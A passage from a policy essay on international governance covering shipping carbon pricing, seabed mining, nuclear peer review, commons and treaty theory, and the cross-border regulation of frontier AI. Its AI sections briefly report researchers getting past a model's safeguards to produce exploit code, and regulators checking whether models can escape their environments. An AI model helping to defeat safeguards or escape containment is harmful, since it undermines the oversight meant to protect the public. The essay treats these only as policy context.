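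The members still had to adopt the plan formally in October 2025. Four days before the meeting, three members of the American cabinet rejected the plan and said their government was considering visa restrictions and other measures against countries that supported it (Mcarthur, *US Rejects UN’s Global Carbon Tax Proposal*, 2025). Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, according to the ship-certification company Bureau Veritas. Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) notes that some of the 57 had voted for the plan in April.

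The members met again in London from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and once more did not adopt the plan. The United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that most members, including China, Brazil and the European Union, still supported the plan. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the chairman of the American maritime regulator threatened sanctions on the ships and cargo of countries that backed it. The American government has instead proposed a voluntary reward scheme that would count liquefied natural gas as an eligible fuel, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026).

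The meeting produced a three-page outline and no legal text. The outline replaces the two limits with a single limit that would later split into two. It would also let a shipping company meet its obligation by investing in cleaner shipping, and perhaps earn a return on the investment. A delegate told Carbon Brief that "no one really knows how it is supposed to work". The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Negotiations resume in April 2027, and the adjourned adoption session could reopen on 15 October 2027, according to The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions*.

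The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that a divided membership would find it harder to write the guidelines and check compliance afterwards (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). His concern is reasonable because ports would have to do much of the enforcing, and American ports are among the busiest. But waiting has also helped the plan's opponents. Tonga, which supports strong rules, complained that the outline only put off the main disputes until the next session.

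The dispute also shows a weakness in using trade to hold an agreement together. Montreal's trade limits put pressure on countries outside the agreement, and they worked partly because the largest economies were inside it. In this dispute, the United States used the same kind of pressure against countries that wanted to join a new agreement. Those countries had to weigh a long-term benefit to the climate against a possible loss of American trade the next year.

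Since 2024, the European Union has charged ships for carbon emissions on voyages to and from its ports, without waiting for a global agreement. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, wants a global scheme to replace such charges so that its members do not pay twice for the same emissions. Even a regional rule that covers only part of the problem can therefore give an industry a reason to support a global one.

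### The deep seabed

The United States has gone further with the deep seabed by setting up its own licensing system. Parts of the Pacific floor are covered with potato-sized nodules of rock that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. They grow by a few millimetres in a million years, so whoever takes them leaves none for later generations. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that the seabed beyond national borders belong to everyone, and the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made it the "common heritage of mankind".

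No country can claim any of this seabed, and those who mine it must do so for the benefit of humanity. The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, awards mining contracts and is supposed to share the proceeds. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) describes the Authority's 36-member executive council, which reserves seats for major consumers of the seabed's metals, exporters of those metals, investors, and developing countries with special interests. Under the convention, a company from a rich country that wanted a site had to propose an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The Authority then kept one half for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Since the applicant did not know which half the Authority would take, it had no reason to make one worse than the other.

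President Reagan refused to sign the convention. His government objected to limits on production, to rules that could force companies to sell their technology to the Enterprise, and to a council in which other countries could outvote the United States. The United States had passed its own seabed mining law in 1980, and several European countries and Japan had similar laws. The convention's supporters made concessions because they faced the prospect of two rival systems. A second agreement in 1994 removed the production limits and the forced technology sales, and required the Enterprise to work on commercial terms. It also reserved a council seat for the United States if it joined, and allowed groups of members with particular interests to block decisions.

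The American government signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved the convention. The other countries gave up much of the original plan without gaining the United States as a member. The postal union also rewrote its rules to satisfy the United States, but it kept the country as a member.

For decades this mattered little, because nobody could mine the deep seabed at a profit. The Authority issued exploration contracts and in 2014 began work on rules for commercial mining, which it has still not finished. In July 2026 its council again failed to agree on issues including how to share the profits, and postponed further talks until March 2027, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). By that July, 46 countries wanted a ban or a pause until scientists know more about the damage mining would do.

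The Metals Company, a Canadian firm with exploration contracts from the Authority, lost patience and announced in March 2025 that its American subsidiary would apply for permission to mine under the 1980 law instead. The next month President Trump ordered his officials to speed up such permits. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, had already warned that mining without the Authority's approval would violate international law. The United States argues that it never accepted the convention and may use the deep seabed as it uses other international waters.

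The company is now using both systems. In July 2026 the Authority extended one of its subsidiaries' exploration contracts by five years, while another subsidiary was seeking American permits for many of the same areas. The Authority had begun an inquiry into whether the company was breaking its contracts, and two subsidiaries challenged the inquiry at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. On 18 July the tribunal let the inquiry continue but told the Authority to respect the subsidiaries' right to a fair procedure.

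The American agency in charge, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, has certified the company's exploration application, an early stage in the process. Conservation groups sued over the lack of public documents, as Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) announced. The company expects a decision on both exploration and commercial mining by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). (The seabed leases that the American government awarded in November, which Tomassoni (2026) covers in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, are in the country's own waters, where the Authority has no say.)

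Japan could refuse nodules mined under an American permit, much as it refused undocumented tuna. The Metals Company's plans in 2025 included processing nodules in Japan, which is a member of the convention, and the convention forbids its members to recognise claims to minerals that anyone obtains outside its rules. But refusing the nodules would bring Japan into dispute with the United States, its main ally, and mean giving up metals it wants.

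### Nuclear operators as one another's inspectors

Nuclear power resembles AI more closely than the seabed does, because the main concern is an accident that harms people who had no part in it. On 28 March 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there had made the same mistake but noticed it in time. Nobody had passed a clear warning to the crew at Three Mile Island. AI developers had a comparable problem in 2026, when one testing firm's mistake affected several developers before any of them knew about it.

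The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island released little radiation, but it hurt every American nuclear company. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for a time and demanded costly changes at all plants, while public opposition grew. That December the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect their plants. An INPO team, which includes staff from other companies' plants, visits each site about every two years and spends roughly two weeks watching people work. INPO also analyses mishaps at individual plants and sends the lessons to all the others.

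INPO grades each plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It keeps its reports confidential, which encourages employees to speak openly, but at a yearly meeting the companies' chief executives learn how their plants compare. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote the standard account, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), found that embarrassment in front of their peers strongly motivated the executives.

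INPO's criticism was not always enough. During the 1980s it repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but Philadelphia Electric, the company that ran the plant, did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told Philadelphia Electric's directors that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the two most senior executives soon left. The company gave way only when the regulator had closed the plant and INPO's approval could affect when it reopened.

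Operators also had financial reasons to heed INPO's judgments. The industry's own insurance company requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Under American law, if an accident at one plant causes more damage than that plant's insurance covers, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor. Each operator therefore has a direct financial interest in how carefully the others work. Operators also had less to hide from one another than AI developers do, because most had a monopoly on selling electricity in their own territory.

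Emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell from several a year per reactor in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the regulator was tightening its own rules at the same time, and nobody can cleanly separate the two effects. INPO and the regulator also both missed problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, also helped cause the 2003 blackout by failing to trim trees near its power lines.

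The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe and turned public opinion against nuclear power, even in countries with quite different reactors. Operators from around the world responded in 1989 by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), modelled largely on INPO. They held the first meeting in Moscow, even though the Cold War had not ended, and Western and Soviet engineers began to visit one another's plants.

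WANO had much less behind it. Its members answered to dozens of national regulators, some of them weak or close to the companies they supervised, and it had no regulator of its own to turn to when a member ignored its advice. It also had no common insurer that could raise a careless operator's premiums. In its early years a plant received an inspection only if it asked for one, and many of the operators were state companies whose managers had less to fear from the opinion of foreign colleagues than from their own ministries. (The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear sites, but mainly to make sure that countries do not divert material into weapons.)

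On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and knocked out the power for its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. Engineers at the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, had calculated in 2008 that a wave of up to 15.7 metres was possible, but the company put off building stronger defences. Reviews by the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) had focused on how staff ran plants and paid little attention to whether the plants' design could survive such a wave.

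WANO's members afterwards agreed to review every plant at least once every four years and extended the reviews to emergency planning and some aspects of design. WANO still cannot fine an operator or close a plant. If the chief executive and the other members fail to persuade an operator to improve, they can expel it, but the badly run plant would then stay open with fewer outsiders watching it.

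## What makes such cooperation hold without a world government?

Governments that sign treaties have much the same problem as WANO, because no court or police force can make a country join. Two bodies of research deal with this problem. Ostrom and her colleagues studied how small groups manage their own forests, fisheries and irrigation systems. The economist Scott Barrett used game theory to work out which treaties countries would keep voluntarily.

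### Eight features of commons that last

Ostrom spent weeks searching her cases for specific rules that explained why some commons had lasted for centuries. She found none, and recalled in a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009) "thinking that I was a dope". She then looked for more general features and arrived at eight, which she called design principles:

1. Everyone knows where the resource ends and who may use it. Without this, people who hold back may only be leaving more for strangers.
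2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people take is in proportion to the work, materials or money they put in.
3. Most of the people who must follow the rules can help to change them.
4. The people who check on the resource and its users answer to those users, or are users themselves.
5. Penalties start small and depend on how serious the offence is.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
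7. The government accepts the users' right to organise. Otherwise anyone who loses a vote can ask officials to overturn the result.
8. In large systems, small groups work inside bigger ones. Farmers along one irrigation channel might share its water under their own rules, while a larger body divides the water among the channels.

The light penalties surprised Ostrom, who had spent 15 years studying police forces. Economists generally hold that a penalty deters people only if it outweighs the gain from the offence, after allowing for the chance of getting caught. Many villages fined first offenders far less than that. Ostrom concluded that a small fine works mainly by showing the offender that others are watching and showing the neighbours that cheats get caught. It also lets the group keep the goodwill of someone who may have made an honest mistake.

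The principles have held up fairly well. Ostrom reported that of 33 studies testing them that Michael Cox reviewed, 24 gave them moderate or strong support and five counted against them. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies and also found good support. But the principles describe commons that already exist. Ostrom said they do not explain why some groups reach an agreement in the first place, which governments facing a new danger have yet to do.

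### From the village to the planet

Stern compared local commons with global ones such as the climate and found six differences that could affect how people govern them.

| | Local commons | Global commons |
|---|---|---|
| **Scale** | A forest, a pasture or a river basin | The whole planet |
| **Number of users** | Tens to a few thousand | Millions or billions |
| **Awareness** | People set out to use the resource and depend on it | People damage the resource as a side effect of doing something else |
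| **Interests** | Users bear most of the damage themselves | Much of the damage falls on other places and generations |
| **Culture** | Users share customs and institutions | Users live under many legal and political systems |
| **Chance to learn from mistakes** | Good, because the resource recovers within a lifetime and behaves fairly predictably | Poor, because recovery is slow, the science is difficult and there is only one planet |

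Stern rejected outright only one of Ostrom's eight principles, the one about boundaries. A village can turn away a herder who refuses to follow its rules. Governments can decide which countries a climate treaty binds, but they cannot exclude the others from the climate. This matters because several of the other principles depend on boundaries. Villagers accept limits partly because they know that outsiders cannot take whatever they leave. A group that can exclude people can also use exclusion as a further penalty for anyone who ignores its fines.

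Stern kept most of the other principles but changed some of them considerably. In a village, the users can do the monitoring, since they all suffer if someone cheats. The biggest users of a global resource know the most about their effect on it but have a reason to under-report it, so Stern wanted monitors who are independent of them and answer to everyone affected. Stern also doubted that higher authorities should leave users to make their own rules, because companies and local governments can often shift the harm onto others. Higher authorities may need to restrict users' freedom in some respects and support them with expertise and money in others.

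Stern added four principles. Governments should invest in science, because monitors first need to know what to measure. They should bring scientists together with the people a decision affects, because users facing an uncertain forecast are tempted to act on its most optimistic version. They should plan from the start to revise their institutions as knowledge improves. And they should combine several kinds of institution, including private ones. An organisation that publishes companies' environmental records, for example, has no legal power over a multinational but can damage its reputation with customers and investors.

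These additions are sensible but rest on less evidence than Ostrom's original list. Ostrom could compare many local successes with many failures, whereas Stern acknowledged that global commons offer few successes to learn from.

### Are states like villagers?

McGinnis and Ostrom (1992), in *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, gave three reasons for applying lessons from small communities to states. Many of the problems are similar in substance, communities and states face the same underlying choice as Hardin's herders, and a global arrangement that destroys the conditions for local cooperation is unlikely to last.

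The political scientist Robert Keohane studied how states cooperate without a common ruler. Keohane and Ostrom's *Local commons and global interdependence* (1995) connected this work with research on local commons. States have no higher authority to enforce their agreements, and people in some small communities have little outside help enforcing theirs. Both groups can make cooperation worthwhile by cooperating only with those who also cooperate.

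However, many of the communities Ostrom studied operated under a government. Jane Mansbridge pointed out that Ostrom wanted local groups to work within larger structures, such as states, that could supply coercion when needed (*Beyond the Tragedy of the Commons*, 2010). Barrett noted that *Governing the Commons* begins with a fishery at Alanya, in Turkey, where national law had already given the local cooperative authority over such matters (*A Theory of International Cooperation*, 1998). He later called the lack of an outside enforcer the real difference between international commons and local ones (*International Cooperation and the International Commons*, 1999). Ostrom herself, writing with Burger and other colleagues, counted resources that depend on international cooperation among the hardest to manage (*Revisiting the Commons*).

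### Ten countries

A self-enforcing agreement is a treaty that each member prefers to keep even though no higher authority can force it to. Barrett set out the theory in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and simplified it four years later. The example below uses the simpler version with made-up numbers.

Suppose that ten identical countries can each take a precaution against a shared danger. The precaution costs the country that takes it 10 and gives each of the ten countries, including that one, a benefit of 3. If *k* countries act, then

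*gain to a country that acts = 3k − 10*

*gain to a country that does not = 3k*

A country that takes a precaution gives up 10 and gets back 3, so it loses 7 whether or not other countries act. Yet each precaution is worth 30 to the world.

Now suppose that some of the countries sign a treaty and decide together what to do. A treaty among three achieves nothing because each would lose 1 by acting, but four countries would each gain 2. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop acting because they would lose by continuing. The country that left then gets nothing instead of 2, so it is better off staying. The treaty could make this explicit by taking effect only when four countries have ratified it.

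The six outsiders gain 12 each without contributing anything. If one of them joined, it would be the fifth country to act and would gain only 5, so all six stay out. Together, the members gain 8 and the outsiders gain 72, for a total of 80. If all ten countries acted, each would gain 20, for a total of 200.

The ten could promise to act together, but a country that broke away would gain 27 instead of 20. The other nine couldn't credibly threaten to stop if it did, because they would still gain 17 each by carrying on and nothing by stopping. In the group of four, the threat works because the remaining three would be better off if they stopped.

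Barrett found that the number of countries in the stable group is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit to each country. With a cost of 10 and a benefit of 3, the ratio is 3.33, so the group has four members. The table keeps the cost at 10 and varies the benefit.

| Benefit to each country when one acts | Countries in the stable group | Total gain | Total gain if all ten acted |
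|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 35 | 50 |
| 3 | 4 | 80 | 200 |
| 6 | 2 | 100 | 500 |

All ten countries cooperate only in the first row, where they have little to gain. As the benefit grows, fewer countries are needed to make acting worthwhile, so more can leave the work to others. By the last row, the treaty delivers only a fifth of what full cooperation would. Barrett's result is discouraging because it means that voluntary treaties tend to fall furthest short when the world needs them most.

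If the benefit rose above 10, each country would act without a treaty. Barrett thinks rich countries were close to this position on the ozone layer, which makes the Montreal Protocol a less encouraging precedent than it seems.

### Would it help if countries kept their promises?

The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in the 1990s that countries usually keep their treaties, so formal penalties are rarely needed. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that countries keep their treaties because they mostly sign ones that demand little.

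In the ten-country example, only four countries join, even though every member complies. International custom obliges countries to keep the treaties they have joined, but not to join them. Barrett therefore sees participation as the main problem. A penalty large enough to stop a country from leaving is also large enough to stop it from cheating, since the worst a cheating member can do is behave as if it had left.

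A treaty can also attract every country by requiring almost nothing of them. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) observed that nearly every country had joined the 1992 United Nations climate convention and all members had complied with it, but it did not require anyone to cut emissions. Barrett set three tests for a climate treaty: countries must join it, they must comply with it, and it must require large cuts. A treaty can easily pass one or two of these tests, so a large membership is little evidence that it works.

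### Penalties and payments

In the ten-country example, an outsider that joins a group already acting ends up 7 worse off, so any penalty above 7 on outsiders would make joining the better choice. Suppose the four members impose a penalty of 8 on each outsider, perhaps by restricting trade. An outsider's gain falls from 12 to 4, and it can get 5 by joining. The same applies to each remaining country, until all ten have joined, each gains 20, and there are no outsiders left to penalise. A country that then left would get 27 minus the penalty of 8, or 19, so it would stay.

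This works only if outsiders believe that members would impose the penalty, even though trade restrictions usually hurt both sides. Barrett gives an example from the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules let a member retaliate when another breaks them. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and a WTO panel ruled against it. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive products, including citrus fruit from Florida, a closely contested state in presidential elections. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the European ones were due to begin. The threat was credible because European governments had steel exports to protect, and neither side considered leaving an organisation that gave it access to so many markets.

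The ozone treaty's trade limits were credible for a similar reason, since members protected themselves by restricting trade. If they had kept buying from countries outside the treaty, production would have moved there, and members would have lost both the industry and much of the environmental benefit.

Barrett concludes that paying outsiders to join makes almost no difference, on its own, to how much countries cooperate. When a fifth country acts, the four members gain 3 each, or 12 in total, so they could pay it slightly more than the 7 it would lose and still benefit. But one of the original members could then leave and expect the other four countries to keep acting, since four countries still gain by doing so, and it would collect 12 as an outsider.

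Payments can still help alongside penalties. Some countries contribute to a problem but would gain little from solving it, and punishing them for staying out would be unfair and could provoke resistance. If members cover those countries' costs, they can more reasonably penalise any that still refuse.

### What the model leaves out

Real countries differ in how much they gain from precaution and how much danger they create. If a precaution cost one country 10 and gained it 12, that country would act whatever the others did. Another country might create half of the danger, and its staying out would do more harm than several smaller countries staying out. With identical countries, the model cannot predict which four will join. If they had to decide in turn, the first six would refuse and leave the precautions to the last four, which gives every country a reason to refuse early.

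The model also assumes that governments know the costs and benefits and can see who has acted. But a government that doubts the danger may estimate the benefit at 1 instead of 3 and demand more from its partners before it joins. If countries can hide what they do, their partners won't know when to stop cooperating or whom to penalise.

In the ten-country example, countries choose only once. Countries that deal with one another every year can punish defection later. Suppose all ten agree that if anyone defects, they will all stop acting forever. A defector would gain an extra 7 in the first year and lose 20 in every year after that. Barrett also doubts that they would carry out this threat, because the countries could meet again, forgive the defector and all be better off.

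A milder punishment requires the defector to make amends by acting alone for a year while the others stop. In a group of four, the other three gain 3 each during that year instead of their usual 2, so they are willing to punish. In a group of ten, the other nine would gain 3 each instead of 20 and would prefer to forgive. Even with repeated dealings, full cooperation is possible among at most four countries with these numbers. Some later models allow larger groups if countries can commit for many years, or if a defection causes a damaging delay before everyone can reach a lasting agreement.

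Finally, the example assumes that every precaution brings the same benefit, which leaves out the possibility of a threshold beyond which damage becomes catastrophic. Suppose instead that a disaster will cost each country 50 unless at least eight act. If seven are already acting, the eighth can pay 10 to avoid losing 50, so acting is in its interest. A threshold can therefore make cooperation much easier, provided everyone knows where it is. In laboratory games that Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg reported in 2012, groups of ten players usually avoided a simulated climate disaster when they knew the threshold, but nearly always failed when they knew only the range in which it lay.

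A catastrophic threshold also makes it dangerous for countries to punish a defector by suspending their own precautions, because this may bring on the disaster that the agreement was meant to prevent. Trade restrictions avoid this problem because members can keep up their precautions while they punish.

### A checklist

The research and the historical cases suggest six conditions that help an agreement hold. Strength in one can sometimes make up for weakness in another. For example, the ozone treaty could restrict trade with non-members, which helps explain why it has far more members than Barrett's basic model would normally predict.

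- The countries and companies that matter most are few, and all of them take part, as with the four sealing powers in 1911.
- Members can observe one another's conduct, or at least its effects.
- Members can penalise outsiders or pay them to join, and outsiders believe that they will.
- Those who create the danger also stand to lose from it, so their interests overlap with everyone else's.
- The world can survive the first mistakes and learn from them.
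- National authorities can enforce the rules at home, as American and Canadian regulators do for the electricity grid.

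## Why does public-utility regulation weaken at a national border?

Regulators on each side of a border can separately enforce a shared safety standard, but it is harder for them to divide authority over prices, licences and the duty to serve. Rhode Island and Massachusetts faced part of this problem a century ago.

### The Attleboro gap

In 1917 the Narragansett Electric Lighting Company of Providence, Rhode Island, agreed to supply the electric company in Attleboro, Massachusetts, for 20 years at a set rate. It delivered the current at the state line, and the Attleboro company dismantled its own generating plant. Then generating costs rose, and Narragansett began to lose money on the contract. Rhode Island's utility commission found that these losses would harm the company's other customers, more than 70,000 of them in Rhode Island, and approved a higher rate for Attleboro.

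In *Public Utilities Commission of Rhode Island v. Attleboro Steam & Electric Company* (1927), the US Supreme Court struck down the new rate. The majority reasoned that if Rhode Island could raise the price to help its residents, Massachusetts could lower it to help its own, and concluded that only Congress could regulate the sale. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, calling the problem essentially local because Attleboro took less than 3% of Narragansett's electricity.

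Congress had passed no law on such sales, so after the ruling nobody could regulate their price. Lawyers called this the Attleboro gap. In 1935 Congress gave a federal agency the power to regulate it, and the US Supreme Court later described this as the main purpose of that part of the law. *Attleboro Revisited* (1983) credits the ruling with prompting a similar law for natural gas in 1938.

Countries have no shared legislature that could close such a gap, as Congress can for the US states. They also have no shared court that can bar two governments from regulating a sale, so both may regulate the same AI company and give it contradictory orders.

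### Licences and the host state

Only the state that hosts a frontier developer could stop the developer's work everywhere by withdrawing its licence. The United States has no general licensing law for AI, but in June 2026 it used export controls to similar effect.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off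 both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Any other country could have banned the models within its own territory, but could not have withdrawn them worldwide or kept them running for its own citizens.

A licence under Representative Jayapal's framework would have the same limits. It would allow American inspectors to enter a laboratory in California, but a Kenyan licence would cover only what the developer did in Kenya.

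### Serving everyone when the law forbids it

A utility must treat customers in the same position alike. Export controls can forbid this, because they may require a company to treat two customers with identical needs and equally clean records differently based on their nationality or location. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to check who their users were.

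The government also readmitted customers in an order that favoured Americans. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for others, including foreign partners, when the controls ended. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) had relayed a report that even the closest American allies would have to do without the models. In Canada, Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, called the ban "a massive wake-up call", according to BetaKit's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*. (Cohere competes with Anthropic and stands to gain if customers worry about depending on an American supplier.)

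A government can have good reasons to limit access to a model that finds and exploits software flaws. Within one country, a utility regulator could weigh those reasons against the customer's need, and a customer who lost could usually appeal. A Toronto hospital that had built its software around Fable 5 had no Canadian regulator that could hear its case against the American government.

The same conflict arises over computing power. In November 2026 the American export-control agency, BIS, issued a rule to stop companies from getting round limits on chip exports by renting the chips in another country (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a data centre using the controlled chips now needs an American licence to provide significant computing to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. Suppose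 Malaysia declared its data centres to be utilities and required them to serve any customer who could pay. If a Chinese developer applied, a data centre with the controlled chips might have to break either Malaysian or American law.

### Who pays for a model that everyone uses?

The Rhode Island commission worried that if Attleboro paid too little, customers in Rhode Island would have to make up the difference. More would be at stake with AI, because a company can train a model once and sell access to it in every country.

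Suppose a developer spends $12 billion a year on training and $8 billion on running its models, and half of their use is abroad. An even split would charge customers at home and abroad $10 billion each. But the home regulator wants low prices for local businesses, so it lets the company collect only $7 billion there. That covers the $4 billion cost of serving home customers and $3 billion of the training, and the regulator expects foreign customers to pay the rest. If foreign regulators do the same, the company collects $14 billion and falls $6 billion short.

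American states have the same temptation when one electricity company serves several of them, but federal regulators and courts can settle many of the disputes. If no one could settle such disputes between countries, an AI company might cut its spending or charge more in countries that didn't regulate its prices, which would often be those with little power to object.

If a regulator lets an AI developer recover the cost of secure test facilities through its prices, the developer's customers pay for protection that also benefits people in other countries. A regulator that counts only the benefits at home will approve too little safety spending.

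### Whose safety does the regulator protect?

A host regulator answers to the host state's voters. When the American government lifted the June controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that it had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised American agencies early access to powerful new models, staff to help test them and advance notice of its reports on misuse, but it offered other governments no equivalent list.

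Foreigners can still benefit from such arrangements, because a competent American regulator will reduce a danger for everyone when it threatens Americans and foreigners alike. The order, for example, followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic worked with the government on a filter that blocks that method more than 99% of the time, and Fable's customers around the world received it.

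The interests of a regulating country and of people abroad diverge when the country gets the benefits of an activity but others share the danger. For example, American agencies may learn a great deal from a test of a model's hacking skill that puts a company in Brazil at risk. Interests can also diverge over access to chips. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for an American law, describes keeping the country's lead in computing power as a "frontier safety strategy" and recommends stronger export controls. Indonesia's government might reasonably ask why its own access to chips should be limited to preserve that lead.

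### Ways round strict rules

Anthropic disputed the reason for the June order partly by testing other models. In one case, Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that every model it tested could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, foreigners who were denied the product under the order could still get the ability that had caused the alarm from other models.

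The American government could turn off Fable because the model ran on servers that Anthropic and its partners controlled, but the government could not have recalled an open-weight model.

A developer can also move its work to another country. The November rule shows that a host state can sometimes still restrict that work by controlling the supply of chips. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the rule was already delaying Chinese models, including GLM-5.5, but also attributes the delays to steps OpenAI and Anthropic had taken to stop rivals from training on their models' answers.

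But the rule is meant to keep computing power from China, not to make experiments safer. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many sales to companies with American headquarters, so it would do little to stop an American developer from moving a risky test to Singapore. Congress could pass a safety law that bound American companies wherever they ran their tests. To escape it, a developer would have to move its headquarters, and perhaps its owners and staff, which would cost far more than renting servers abroad.

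### Europe's conditions of entry

A government with a large market can set conditions for selling to its people, even if it has no authority in a foreign company's home country. The FCC changed the prices foreign telephone companies charged by limiting what American companies could pay them. The EU's AI Act works in a similar way.

Developers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted by The Next Web, said that an American address does not protect a company, and that refusing a request for information or blocking an evaluation can itself lead to a fine. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises a regulation that has been in force since 10 August 2026. The regulation covers how developers must give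 the Commission access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts.

These powers cover some of the dangers that came to light in the summer. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. According to Constantin, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests for information went to such developers around the world. One question was whether their models run in environments that the models cannot escape.

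European rules can also protect people elsewhere. If a developer finds it cheaper to build one version of a model than two, it may apply Europe's standards everywhere, which political scientists call the Brussels effect. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, notes that most leading Western developers have signed the EU's voluntary code on how to comply, though Meta has not. The Brussels effect should be strongest for safeguards that a developer trains into the model. A developer can more easily limit paperwork or a release delay to Europe. Bertuzzi expects some advanced models to reach Europeans a few weeks late for this reason.

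The main weakness is that the conditions apply to products. The AI Act exempts research done before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also exempts a model that a company uses purely for its own internal processes, unless the model is essential to a service for others or its use affects people's rights. Stanciuc reports that, according to people Bloomberg interviewed, the summer's break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

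The Commission probably has the better argument when the model is already on sale in Europe, since its developer must keep assessing the risks it poses. Its argument is weaker for the OpenAI prototype, which was never meant for customers. If a developer trained a dangerous model in Texas, used it there for its own research and never sold it in Europe, the Commission would have little power over that model, even if it were the company's most capable. The Commission has not yet tested either argument. In early December a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies, and the formal investigations might not open until January.

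The Commission may also struggle to examine the models it does cover. According to The Next Web, the EU had sought access to Mythos for months before Anthropic agreed in June to share it. The June order would have barred all foreigners, including European inspectors. No legal conflict arose because the AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers. If the US government issued such an order now, the EU could fine a developer for refusing an inspection that American law forbade. Staffing also limits the AI Office, where only 40 of 140 employees worked on AI safety before enforcement began, according to Agence Europe.

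Political pressure could weaken enforcement too. After the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a separate law on digital markets, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews that the US government might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on its commercial interests. The EU buys enough from American AI companies to make its conditions matter, but it also exports a great deal to the United States, which leaves it exposed to tariffs.

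Smaller countries face the same risk of retaliation but lack a large market, so a developer might stop selling in one of them rather than meet its conditions. Smaller countries would have more influence if many of them adopted the same conditions together, which is an idea behind proposals for an international body that would certify whole jurisdictions.

### American rules for American laboratories

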